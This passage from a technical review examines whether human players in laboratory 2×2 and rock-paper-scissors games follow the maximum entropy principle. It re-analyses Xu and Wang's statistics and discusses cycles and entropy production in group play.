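Over all 500 rounds, the equilibrium prediction was less accurate than a prediction based on observing one pair. A simple model in which players tend to repeat choices that have earned good payoffs was about as accurate as a prediction based on observing 14 pairs. Researchers could test the entropy formula by estimating its temperature from the same thirty games and checking whether it predicts as accurately as this model.

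### Games in which both players can gain

If people's joint choices maximised entropy in general, independence should also hold in games where the total payoff isn't fixed. In *Behavioral Spillovers and Cognitive Load in Multiple Games* (2010), Bednar, Chen and colleagues had six fixed pairs play each of four such games for at least 200 rounds. They were studying how playing one game affects behaviour in another, and used entropy to measure how varied people's behaviour was. Xu and colleagues calculated the maximum entropies from these results.

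In all four games, a player either cooperates or acts selfishly. The first three columns give payoffs, with the cooperator's payoff first when only one player cooperates.

| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates | Neither | Observed entropy | Maximum | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 7, 7 | 2, 10 | 4, 4 | 1.68 | 1.79 | 0.38 |
| Strong alternation | 7, 7 | 4, 14 | 5, 5 | 1.68 | 1.99 | −0.62 |
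| Weak alternation | 7, 7 | 4, 11 | 5, 5 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0.10 |
| Self-interest | 7, 7 | 2, 9 | 10, 10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | – |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better in any single round by acting selfishly, but both do better if both cooperate. Both players cooperated in over half the rounds. Each player's cooperation made the other's more likely, as we would expect from people who will meet again.

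In the strong alternation game, two players who take turns being selfish earn an average of 9 each per round, compared with 7 if both always cooperate. Five of the six pairs learned to take turns. As a result, exactly one player cooperated in 80% of rounds, whereas MaxEnt predicts 50%. That is not a good prediction, although the entropy is still 85% of its maximum.

The weak alternation game looks like a success for MaxEnt only because the pairs' results were pooled. Two pairs learned to take turns, two mostly cooperated, one settled on selfishness and one never settled. The entropies of the individual pairs ranged from 0.44 to 1.91 bits and averaged 1.09, but pooling spreads the rounds fairly evenly over the four combinations of choices and gives an entropy of 1.98 bits. In the self-interest game, both players almost always made the same choice, which left hardly any room for correlation.

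Xu and colleagues noted that entropy fell well short of the maximum in the prisoner's dilemma and strong alternation, neither of which is a constant-sum game. They suggested a parallel with physics, where the principle applies to isolated systems, which exchange no energy or matter with their surroundings. The parallel is weak because their calculation doesn't use the total payoff. Its only constraints are how often each player makes each choice, and people can know and follow those frequencies equally well in either kind of game. A simpler explanation is that players try to coordinate when they can gain by it and avoid being predictable when their interests are opposed.

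These games therefore count against the general claim that interacting people reach maximum entropy for their given frequencies. One could restrict the claim to constant-sum games, but only after seeing the results, and the restricted claim adds little to what game theory already predicted. Adding the correlation as a constraint wouldn't support the claim either, because it would only reproduce the observed table.

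None of this is a reason to avoid MaxEnt when only the frequencies are known. Someone who also knew the payoffs in strong alternation would have good reason to expect the players to take turns, and so should not treat them as independent.

### Looking for replications

No one seems to have independently repeated the fixed-pair test. *Maxent in Experimental 2×2 Population Games* (2012), a follow-up in which players face changing opponents, says that very few experiments had dealt with entropy. Xu and Wang extended the original test to round-to-round moves using the same data, and called for others to repeat their results under more general conditions. Zheng, Liang and Huang studied a different setting in *Equilibrium state and non-equilibrium steady state in an isolated human system* (2014) and found that the principle of increasing entropy does not always hold for people.

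A useful next test could use existing data from another 90 pairs, described by Erev and colleagues, who played the same ten games without knowing the chances of winning or ever learning their opponents' choices. These players could respond to each other only through their own wins and losses. If their choices were as strongly correlated as those of the fully informed pairs, drifting habits would be the likely cause. If the correlations were much weaker, the informed players were probably responding to each other's choices.

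## Laboratory games in groups, and change over time

Two people who play each other for hundreds of rounds can learn each other's habits, which may be why so many fixed pairs failed the test of independence. Xu and Wang also tested maximum entropy on an experiment in which opponents changed every round. *Maxent in Experimental 2×2 Population Games* reports that the groups' entropies came within about 2% of the maximum. One of its two tests of that fit mixes units, and the groups fail it when the units are made consistent. The same groups moved through their choices in a regular order, which entropy doesn't measure.

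### Selten and Chmura's experiment

The data come from Selten and Chmura's *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games* (2008). They recruited 864 students at the University of Bonn and divided them into 108 groups of eight, each with four row players, who chose up or down, and four column players, who chose left or right. A computer paired row and column players at random in each of 200 rounds. After each round, it showed each player what the opponent had chosen and earned. The students received about €24 on average.

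Each group played one of twelve games whose only equilibrium was in mixed strategies. Six were constant-sum games, with 12 groups each. The other six, with 6 groups each, had a constant added to some payoffs, so the players' total payoff was no longer fixed but each player's best replies stayed the same.

Selten and Chmura compared how well the mixed strategy equilibrium and four alternatives, including quantal response, predict how often people make each choice. Christoph Brunner, Colin Camerer and Jacob Goeree corrected errors in the calculations in a comment, *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, and found that the equilibrium clearly fitted worst and the other four about equally well. Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games*, accepted the corrections but still ranked quantal response below two theories in which players react to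 a small sample of past rounds. The quantal response formula, which Wolpert and Foley derived from entropy, therefore has no clear advantage in predicting these frequencies.

Xu and Wang took the frequencies from the data, as they had for fixed pairs, and asked how the eight players' choices combined.

### Twenty-five group states

They described each round by the number of row players who went up and the number of column players who went left. Each number can be anything from 0 to 4, which makes 25 possible states. If row players go up with probability p and column players go left with probability q, the predicted probability that i go up and j go left is

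P(i, j) = C(4, i) pⁱ(1 − p)⁴⁻ⁱ × C(4, j) qʲ(1 − q)⁴⁻ʲ

where C(4, i) is the number of ways to choose i players out of four. This is a binomial distribution for each role, multiplied together.

In game 4, for example, row players went up 28.6% of the time and column players went left 73.6% of the time. The probability that exactly one row player goes up is 4 × 0.286 × 0.714³, or 41.6%. The probability that exactly three column players go left is 4 × 0.736³ × 0.264, or 42.1%. Both should therefore happen together in 17.5% of rounds, or 35 out of 200.

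The binomial formula comes from giving equal starting weight to the 256 ways in which eight people can each make one of two choices. The state in the example covers 16 of these ways. If we gave equal weight to the 25 states instead, and fixed the same two averages, MaxEnt would predict that state in only 6.7% of rounds. In this case there is good reason to weight the 256 ways equally, because people decide individually and no one chooses a group state.

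### Checking the fit

On average, a group's entropy fell 2.0% short of the maximum. The averages for individual games ranged from 1.1% to 3.7%, and the largest shortfall in any group was 11%. The average shortfall was 1.9% in the constant-sum games and 2.0% in the others, so the approximation doesn't depend on the players' payoffs adding up to a fixed total. Some fixed pairs cooperated or took turns, which is much harder with a new anonymous opponent each round.

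We already know from the fixed pairs that a score of 98% says little. Xu and Wang went further and used the concentration theorem to work out how large a shortfall chance could produce. With 25 states, two fixed averages and probabilities that add up to 1, there are 22 degrees of freedom, for which the 5% threshold of chi-squared is 33.92. For a group that played 200 rounds, the largest acceptable shortfall is therefore

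33.92 / (2 × 200) = 0.0848

The average shortfall was 0.0158, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.0125 to 0.0190. The whole interval is far below 0.0848, so Xu and Wang concluded that the data supported MaxEnt.

But the limit and the average shortfall are in different units. The theorem, in the form they used, requires natural logarithms, so the limit is in nats. They measured entropy with logarithms to base 256, which makes the maximum for eight evenly mixed choices exactly 1. Multiplying by ln 256, or 5.545, converts the average shortfall to 0.088 nats, which is slightly above the limit.

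Their other figures confirm the conversion. On the base-256 scale, the frequencies in Selten and Chmura's twelve games imply maximum entropies between about 0.65 and 0.98. Multiplying each by the percentage shortfall that Xu and Wang report for that game, and averaging over the 108 groups, gives 0.016. In nats, the result would be more than five times as large.

The limit is also the wrong standard for an average, because only one group in twenty should exceed it. If the theorem's assumptions held, the average shortfall would be 22/400, or 0.055 nats. The observed average is about five standard errors higher. About a third of the 108 groups exceed the limit, when we would expect about five to do so.

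Chance still explains nearly two thirds of the shortfall. The remainder is about 0.7% of the maximum entropy, so the binomial formula is a good approximation, but the data don't support the stronger claim that the groups differed from it only by chance.

### Rare states and repeated choices

Xu and Wang also compared the 25 predicted counts directly with the observed ones. Chi-squared was above 33.92 in 27 of the 108 groups, again far more than the five or so expected by chance.

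They point out that both tests are only approximate here, because some states rarely occur. In game 4, the formula predicts at least five rounds out of 200 for only ten of the 25 states, and less than one round for another ten. If a group enters a state with an expected count of 0.02 even once, that adds (1 − 0.02)²/0.02, or 48, to chi-squared, which is enough by itself to make the group fail. The same round adds only about 8 to the statistic based on entropy. Some of the 27 failures may therefore be false alarms.

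In the entropy test, the bias is mostly in the opposite direction. States that are almost never expected contribute very little, so independent players would average less than 22, and only about 14 in game 1, where row players rarely went up. The limit of 0.0848 is therefore too high, which makes it harder to blame rare states for the failure of the entropy test.

Repetition better explains the gap between the expected statistic of 22 and the observed average of 35. In game 1 of the fixed-pair experiment, players' tendency to repeat their last choice reduced the effective number of rounds by about a third. A similar reduction here would raise the expected statistic to about 33. The players in a group may therefore have chosen independently of one another in each round, even though each player's choices depended on their own earlier ones.

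### Differences between players

Xu and Wang concluded that in the 27 groups that failed, the states were more concentrated around the group's average than the binomial formula predicts, but their reported calculation implies the opposite. They multiply each state's distance from the average by its expected count minus its observed count, add up the results, and find totals below zero, which would mean that the observed states were further from the average than predicted. Either the formula has the wrong sign or the conclusion is reversed. Selten and Chmura's replication data are public, so someone could settle this quickly.

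We should expect concentration if players in the same role have different habits. Suppose two row players always go up and the other two never do. The group average is 50%, and exactly two players go up in every round. The binomial formula predicts exactly two in only 37.5% of rounds. Selten and Chmura expected such differences. They said they didn't assume that everyone in a role behaved alike, or that anyone used the same probabilities for all 200 rounds.

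The test detects such differences poorly, because it counts how many players went up and ignores which ones. Suppose that in each role two players choose the first option 80% of the time and the other two choose it 20% of the time, all independently. Each person's choices then have 72% of the entropy of a fair coin, yet the entropy that Xu and Wang measure would fall only 2.0% short of the maximum, before any sampling error. With 75% and 25%, the shortfall would be 0.9%, a little more than the excess left after allowing for chance.

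Xu and Wang limit their claim to group outcomes. They also suggest that the result favours the idea that each person randomises, rather than sticking to one choice so that only the population is mixed. The data rule out the extreme case in which nobody ever changes their choice, because the state of a group would then never change, but they still allow large differences between people who all randomise to some extent.

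### From one round to the next

In a separate paper, Xu and Wang returned to the fixed pairs to study moves between rounds. A pair has four possible states, so there are 16 possible moves, including staying in the same state. For each state, they took the row player's and the column player's average actions in the previous round from the data, and used MaxEnt to predict how often the pair had come from each of the four states.

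The table shows game 1, for rounds in which the row player went down and the column player went right.

| Previous round | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Up and left | 74 | 42 |
| Down and left | 89 | 121 |
| Up and right | 286 | 318 |
| Down and right | 958 | 926 |

Of these 1,407 rounds, 11.6% followed a left choice and 25.6% followed an up choice. Multiplying the two shares gives a prediction that 3.0%, or 42 rounds, followed a round with both choices. The actual number was 74, so both players changed together much more often than predicted. The predictions for all four combinations of choices are off by 32 rounds, because once the two averages are fixed, any one count determines the other three. The likelihood-ratio statistic is about 34, against a 5% threshold of 3.84, though repetition again makes that threshold too strict.

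Xu and Wang plotted predicted against observed counts for each game, found regression slopes between 0.995 and 1.020, and concluded that the moves "obey" MaxEnt. As with the regression of entropies, most of this agreement comes from the constraints. The counts in game 1 range from 55 to 1,021, and an error of 32 is hard to see on that scale. The 32 points for each game also represent only 16 different counts, because each move out of one state is a move into another and so appears twice.

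Most of what is interesting about the moves is already in the constraints. If we fixed only how often people went up and left overall, MaxEnt would treat each round as independent of the one before. It would then predict that down and right was followed by down and right about 350 times in game 1, but this happened 958 times. Xu and Wang's prediction of 926 is much closer because the averages for the previous round already include people's tendency to repeat their moves.

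### Order in a flat distribution

Entropy depends only on how often each state occurs, not on their order. Someone who keeps playing rock, paper, scissors in that order uses each option exactly a third of the time. Their choices have the highest possible entropy, but an opponent who notices the pattern can win every round.

The matching pennies game shows the same thing in real data. The fixed pairs who played it seemed to choose independently, and their entropy was almost at its maximum. Xu and Wang's table of moves shows who changed sides after each round, and all four of its counts would be close to 897 if everyone had tossed a fair coin.

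| Who changed | Moves |
|---|---|
| Only the loser | 1,144 |
| Only the winner | 697 |
| Both | 923 |
| Neither | 824 |

When the loser changes their move, the other player becomes the loser and is then the more likely of the two to change. The pair therefore tends to cycle from up and left to up and right, then down and right, then down and left, and back to the start. If we count each step as a quarter turn and subtract steps in the opposite direction, each pair made about nine full turns in 300 rounds.

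Losers changed 58% of the time and winners 45%, so an opponent who noticed the pattern could make money by always betting on the more likely response, which would win about 56% of rounds. The entropy of the next state given the previous one is still 1.97 bits, so this advantage also looks negligible when measured by entropy.

MaxEnt predicts the moves in this game very well, with no error larger than 13, because the constraints include the cycle. For example, column players chose right 59% of the time after up and left, and Xu and Wang used that figure as an input to the calculation.

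### Entropy production

A measure of order in time has to compare each move with its reverse. In the simulated economies where people tossed coins for money, every step was as likely as its reverse, which made all arrangements equally common. But states can be equally common without this symmetry, as when a system always cycles through them in the same order.

The entropy production rate measures the asymmetry. Let Jᵢⱼ be the share of moves that go from state i to state j. The rate is

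σ = ½ Σᵢⱼ (Jᵢⱼ − Jⱼᵢ) log(Jᵢⱼ/Jⱼᵢ)

Each term is zero when a move and its reverse are equally common, and positive otherwise. In matching pennies, pairs of players went from up and left to up and right 281 times and made the reverse move 182 times, out of 3,588 moves. This contributes (99/3,588) × log(281/182), or 0.012 nats. Adding the terms for the other five pairs of states gives 0.063 nats per round, compared with an average of about 0.002 for random play over the same number of rounds.

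In physics, this rate measures the entropy a system produces. *Thermodynamic time asymmetry in nonequilibrium fluctuations* (2007) reports experiments on a driven microscopic particle and an electric circuit in which the asymmetry between forward and reversed fluctuations equalled that entropy. Players in laboratory games give off no corresponding heat, so there the rate is only a statistical measure of direction.

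The entropy production rate is the measure based on changes that allowed Xu and Wang to reject random play when entropy couldn't. They used 16 sets of data on two-player games. Eleven came from the fixed-pair games described earlier, three from tennis matches at Wimbledon, and two from another laboratory game. For each set, they ran 10,000 simulations in which the players chose at random with the observed frequencies. The entropy production rate was significantly higher in the real data than in the simulations in every case except men's tennis.

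They also examined eight laboratory markets for the price cycles that the economist Francis Edgeworth predicted in the nineteenth century, in which sellers undercut each other until prices are so low that a seller can profit by raising them again. The rate of entropy production was significantly above its simulated level in seven of the eight markets. In one of these markets, the distribution of time over four states had 99.5% of the maximum entropy, while the market produced about 0.067 nats of entropy per round.

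A low rate of entropy production does not prove that play is random, because the rate reflects only patterns that differ when the sequence of choices is reversed. A player who repeats the last choice nine times in ten is easy to predict, but the rate is zero because switches from heads to tails are as common as switches back.

### Cycles in the groups of eight

Xu, Wang and Wang (2012), in *Periodic frequencies of the cycles in 2×2 games*, looked for cycles in Selten and Chmura's data. They treated each group's state as a point on a square, with the share of row players choosing up on one axis and the share of column players choosing left on the other. Then they drew a line from the game's equilibrium to the edge of the square and counted the group's crossings in one direction minus its crossings in the other.

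All twelve games had net cycles in the direction that theories of learning predict, and only those in game 9 could be due to chance. The cycles were as frequent in the last hundred rounds as in the first hundred. The next table lists them with the shortfalls in entropy for the same groups.

| Game | Shortfall in entropy | Net cycles in 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 3.2 |
| 2 | 1.7% | 4.0 |
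| 3 | 2.4% | 2.8 |
| 4 | 1.1% | 5.9 |
| 5 | 1.7% | 8.2 |
| 6 | 1.5% | 10.1 |
| 7 | 3.7% | 1.3 |
| 8 | 1.6% | 4.7 |
| 9 | 1.3% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 2.3% | 6.3 |
| 11 | 1.3% | 12.0 |
| 12 | 1.9% | 9.0 |

The games with smaller shortfalls tended to have more cycles (the correlation is −0.54). They should have had fewer if entropy were a good guide to disorder. With twelve games this could be chance, or it could reflect where each game's equilibrium lies, because cycles are faster when the equilibrium is near an even split.

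Evolutionary game theory predicts both the direction of the cycles and their frequency. In its standard model, an option becomes more popular when it earns more than the average. Xu and colleagues found that a version of this model correctly predicted which games would cycle faster, though the real cycles were usually slower than predicted. In game 6, the model predicted 0.107 cycles per round, but the observed frequency was 0.05. Xu and colleagues warn that the agreement may be a coincidence, since how far the equilibrium is from an even split predicts the frequencies about as well.

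### Rock, paper, scissors

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest game in which the choices of a single population can cycle. At equilibrium, players choose each option a third of the time. Xu, Zhou and Wang (2013), in *Cycle frequency in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors games*, had twelve groups of six people play the game and measured 0.029 ± 0.009 cycles per round.

Other researchers doubted that people cycle when they choose in separate rounds. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2014), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock–Paper–Scissors Population Game*, let each player in a group of eight play against the whole group and change options at any moment. A coloured map on the screen showed which options were currently profitable. They saw distinct cycles in this setup, but weak cycles or none when everyone chose at once in separate rounds. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors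 Population Game"* (2013) identified two mathematical mistakes in the counting in an earlier version of this paper. After correcting them, it found significant cycles in all the treatments with separate rounds.

The largest experiment supports the comment. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) divided 360 students at Zhejiang University into 60 groups of six. Each group played 300 rounds. Players were randomly re-paired each round and learned only their own result and their opponent's choice. A tie paid 1, a loss paid nothing, and a win paid 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100, depending on the group.

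Wang and colleagues left out one group in which people hardly changed their choices. In the other 59, people played rock 36% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 32%. The entropy of these averages is 99.9% of the maximum. Even so, 48 of the 59 groups had net cycles from rock to paper to scissors, and the average net cycling was significantly above zero for each of the five payoffs.

| Payoff for a win | Observed cycles per round | Responding to last result | Responding to own last choice |
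|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.026 | −0.001 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.030 | −0.002 |
| 9 | 0.022 | 0.018 | −0.008 |
| 100 | 0.018 | 0.017 | −0.008 |

A group therefore took about 30 to 55 rounds to complete a cycle. The cycles were slightly faster in the second half of the session, so they weren't a passing effect of inexperience.

The last two columns give predictions from two simple models of how people choose. In the better one, each player's chances of staying or switching depend on whether they won, tied or lost the last round. Wang and colleagues measured these chances in the experiment and adjusted nothing to fit the cycles. Winners mostly kept their choice. When a win paid at least 2, losers were most likely to switch to whatever would have beaten their opponent's last choice. The other model, in which each player's next choice depends only on that player's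 last one, predicts almost no cycles. Players must therefore have been influencing one another, even though their overall frequencies looked like independent randomisation.

The group's mix of choices can cycle even if no individual prefers to cycle. Suppose 40% of a large population plays rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors. Winners repeat their choice 60% of the time, everyone else repeats it 30% of the time, and those who switch are equally likely to pick either other option. Paper players win most often, so a larger share of them repeat. In the next round paper leads with 34.0%, ahead of rock with 33.5% and scissors with 32.6%. *The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game* (2019) reports that simulations confirm this effect, as long as winners, losers and players who tie are not all equally likely to repeat. It also notes that nobody has yet explained how people learn these response probabilities.

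This model of responses and the equilibrium both predict that every player will use each option a third of the time in the long run, so data on how often people choose each option can't distinguish them. Players who follow the model can still earn a different amount from those who play at random. When a win pays more than 2, players do better with fewer ties, and Wang and colleagues calculated that the most profitable response rules would earn about 10% more than random play if a win paid a great deal. The students in the experiment earned slightly more than they would have from random play.
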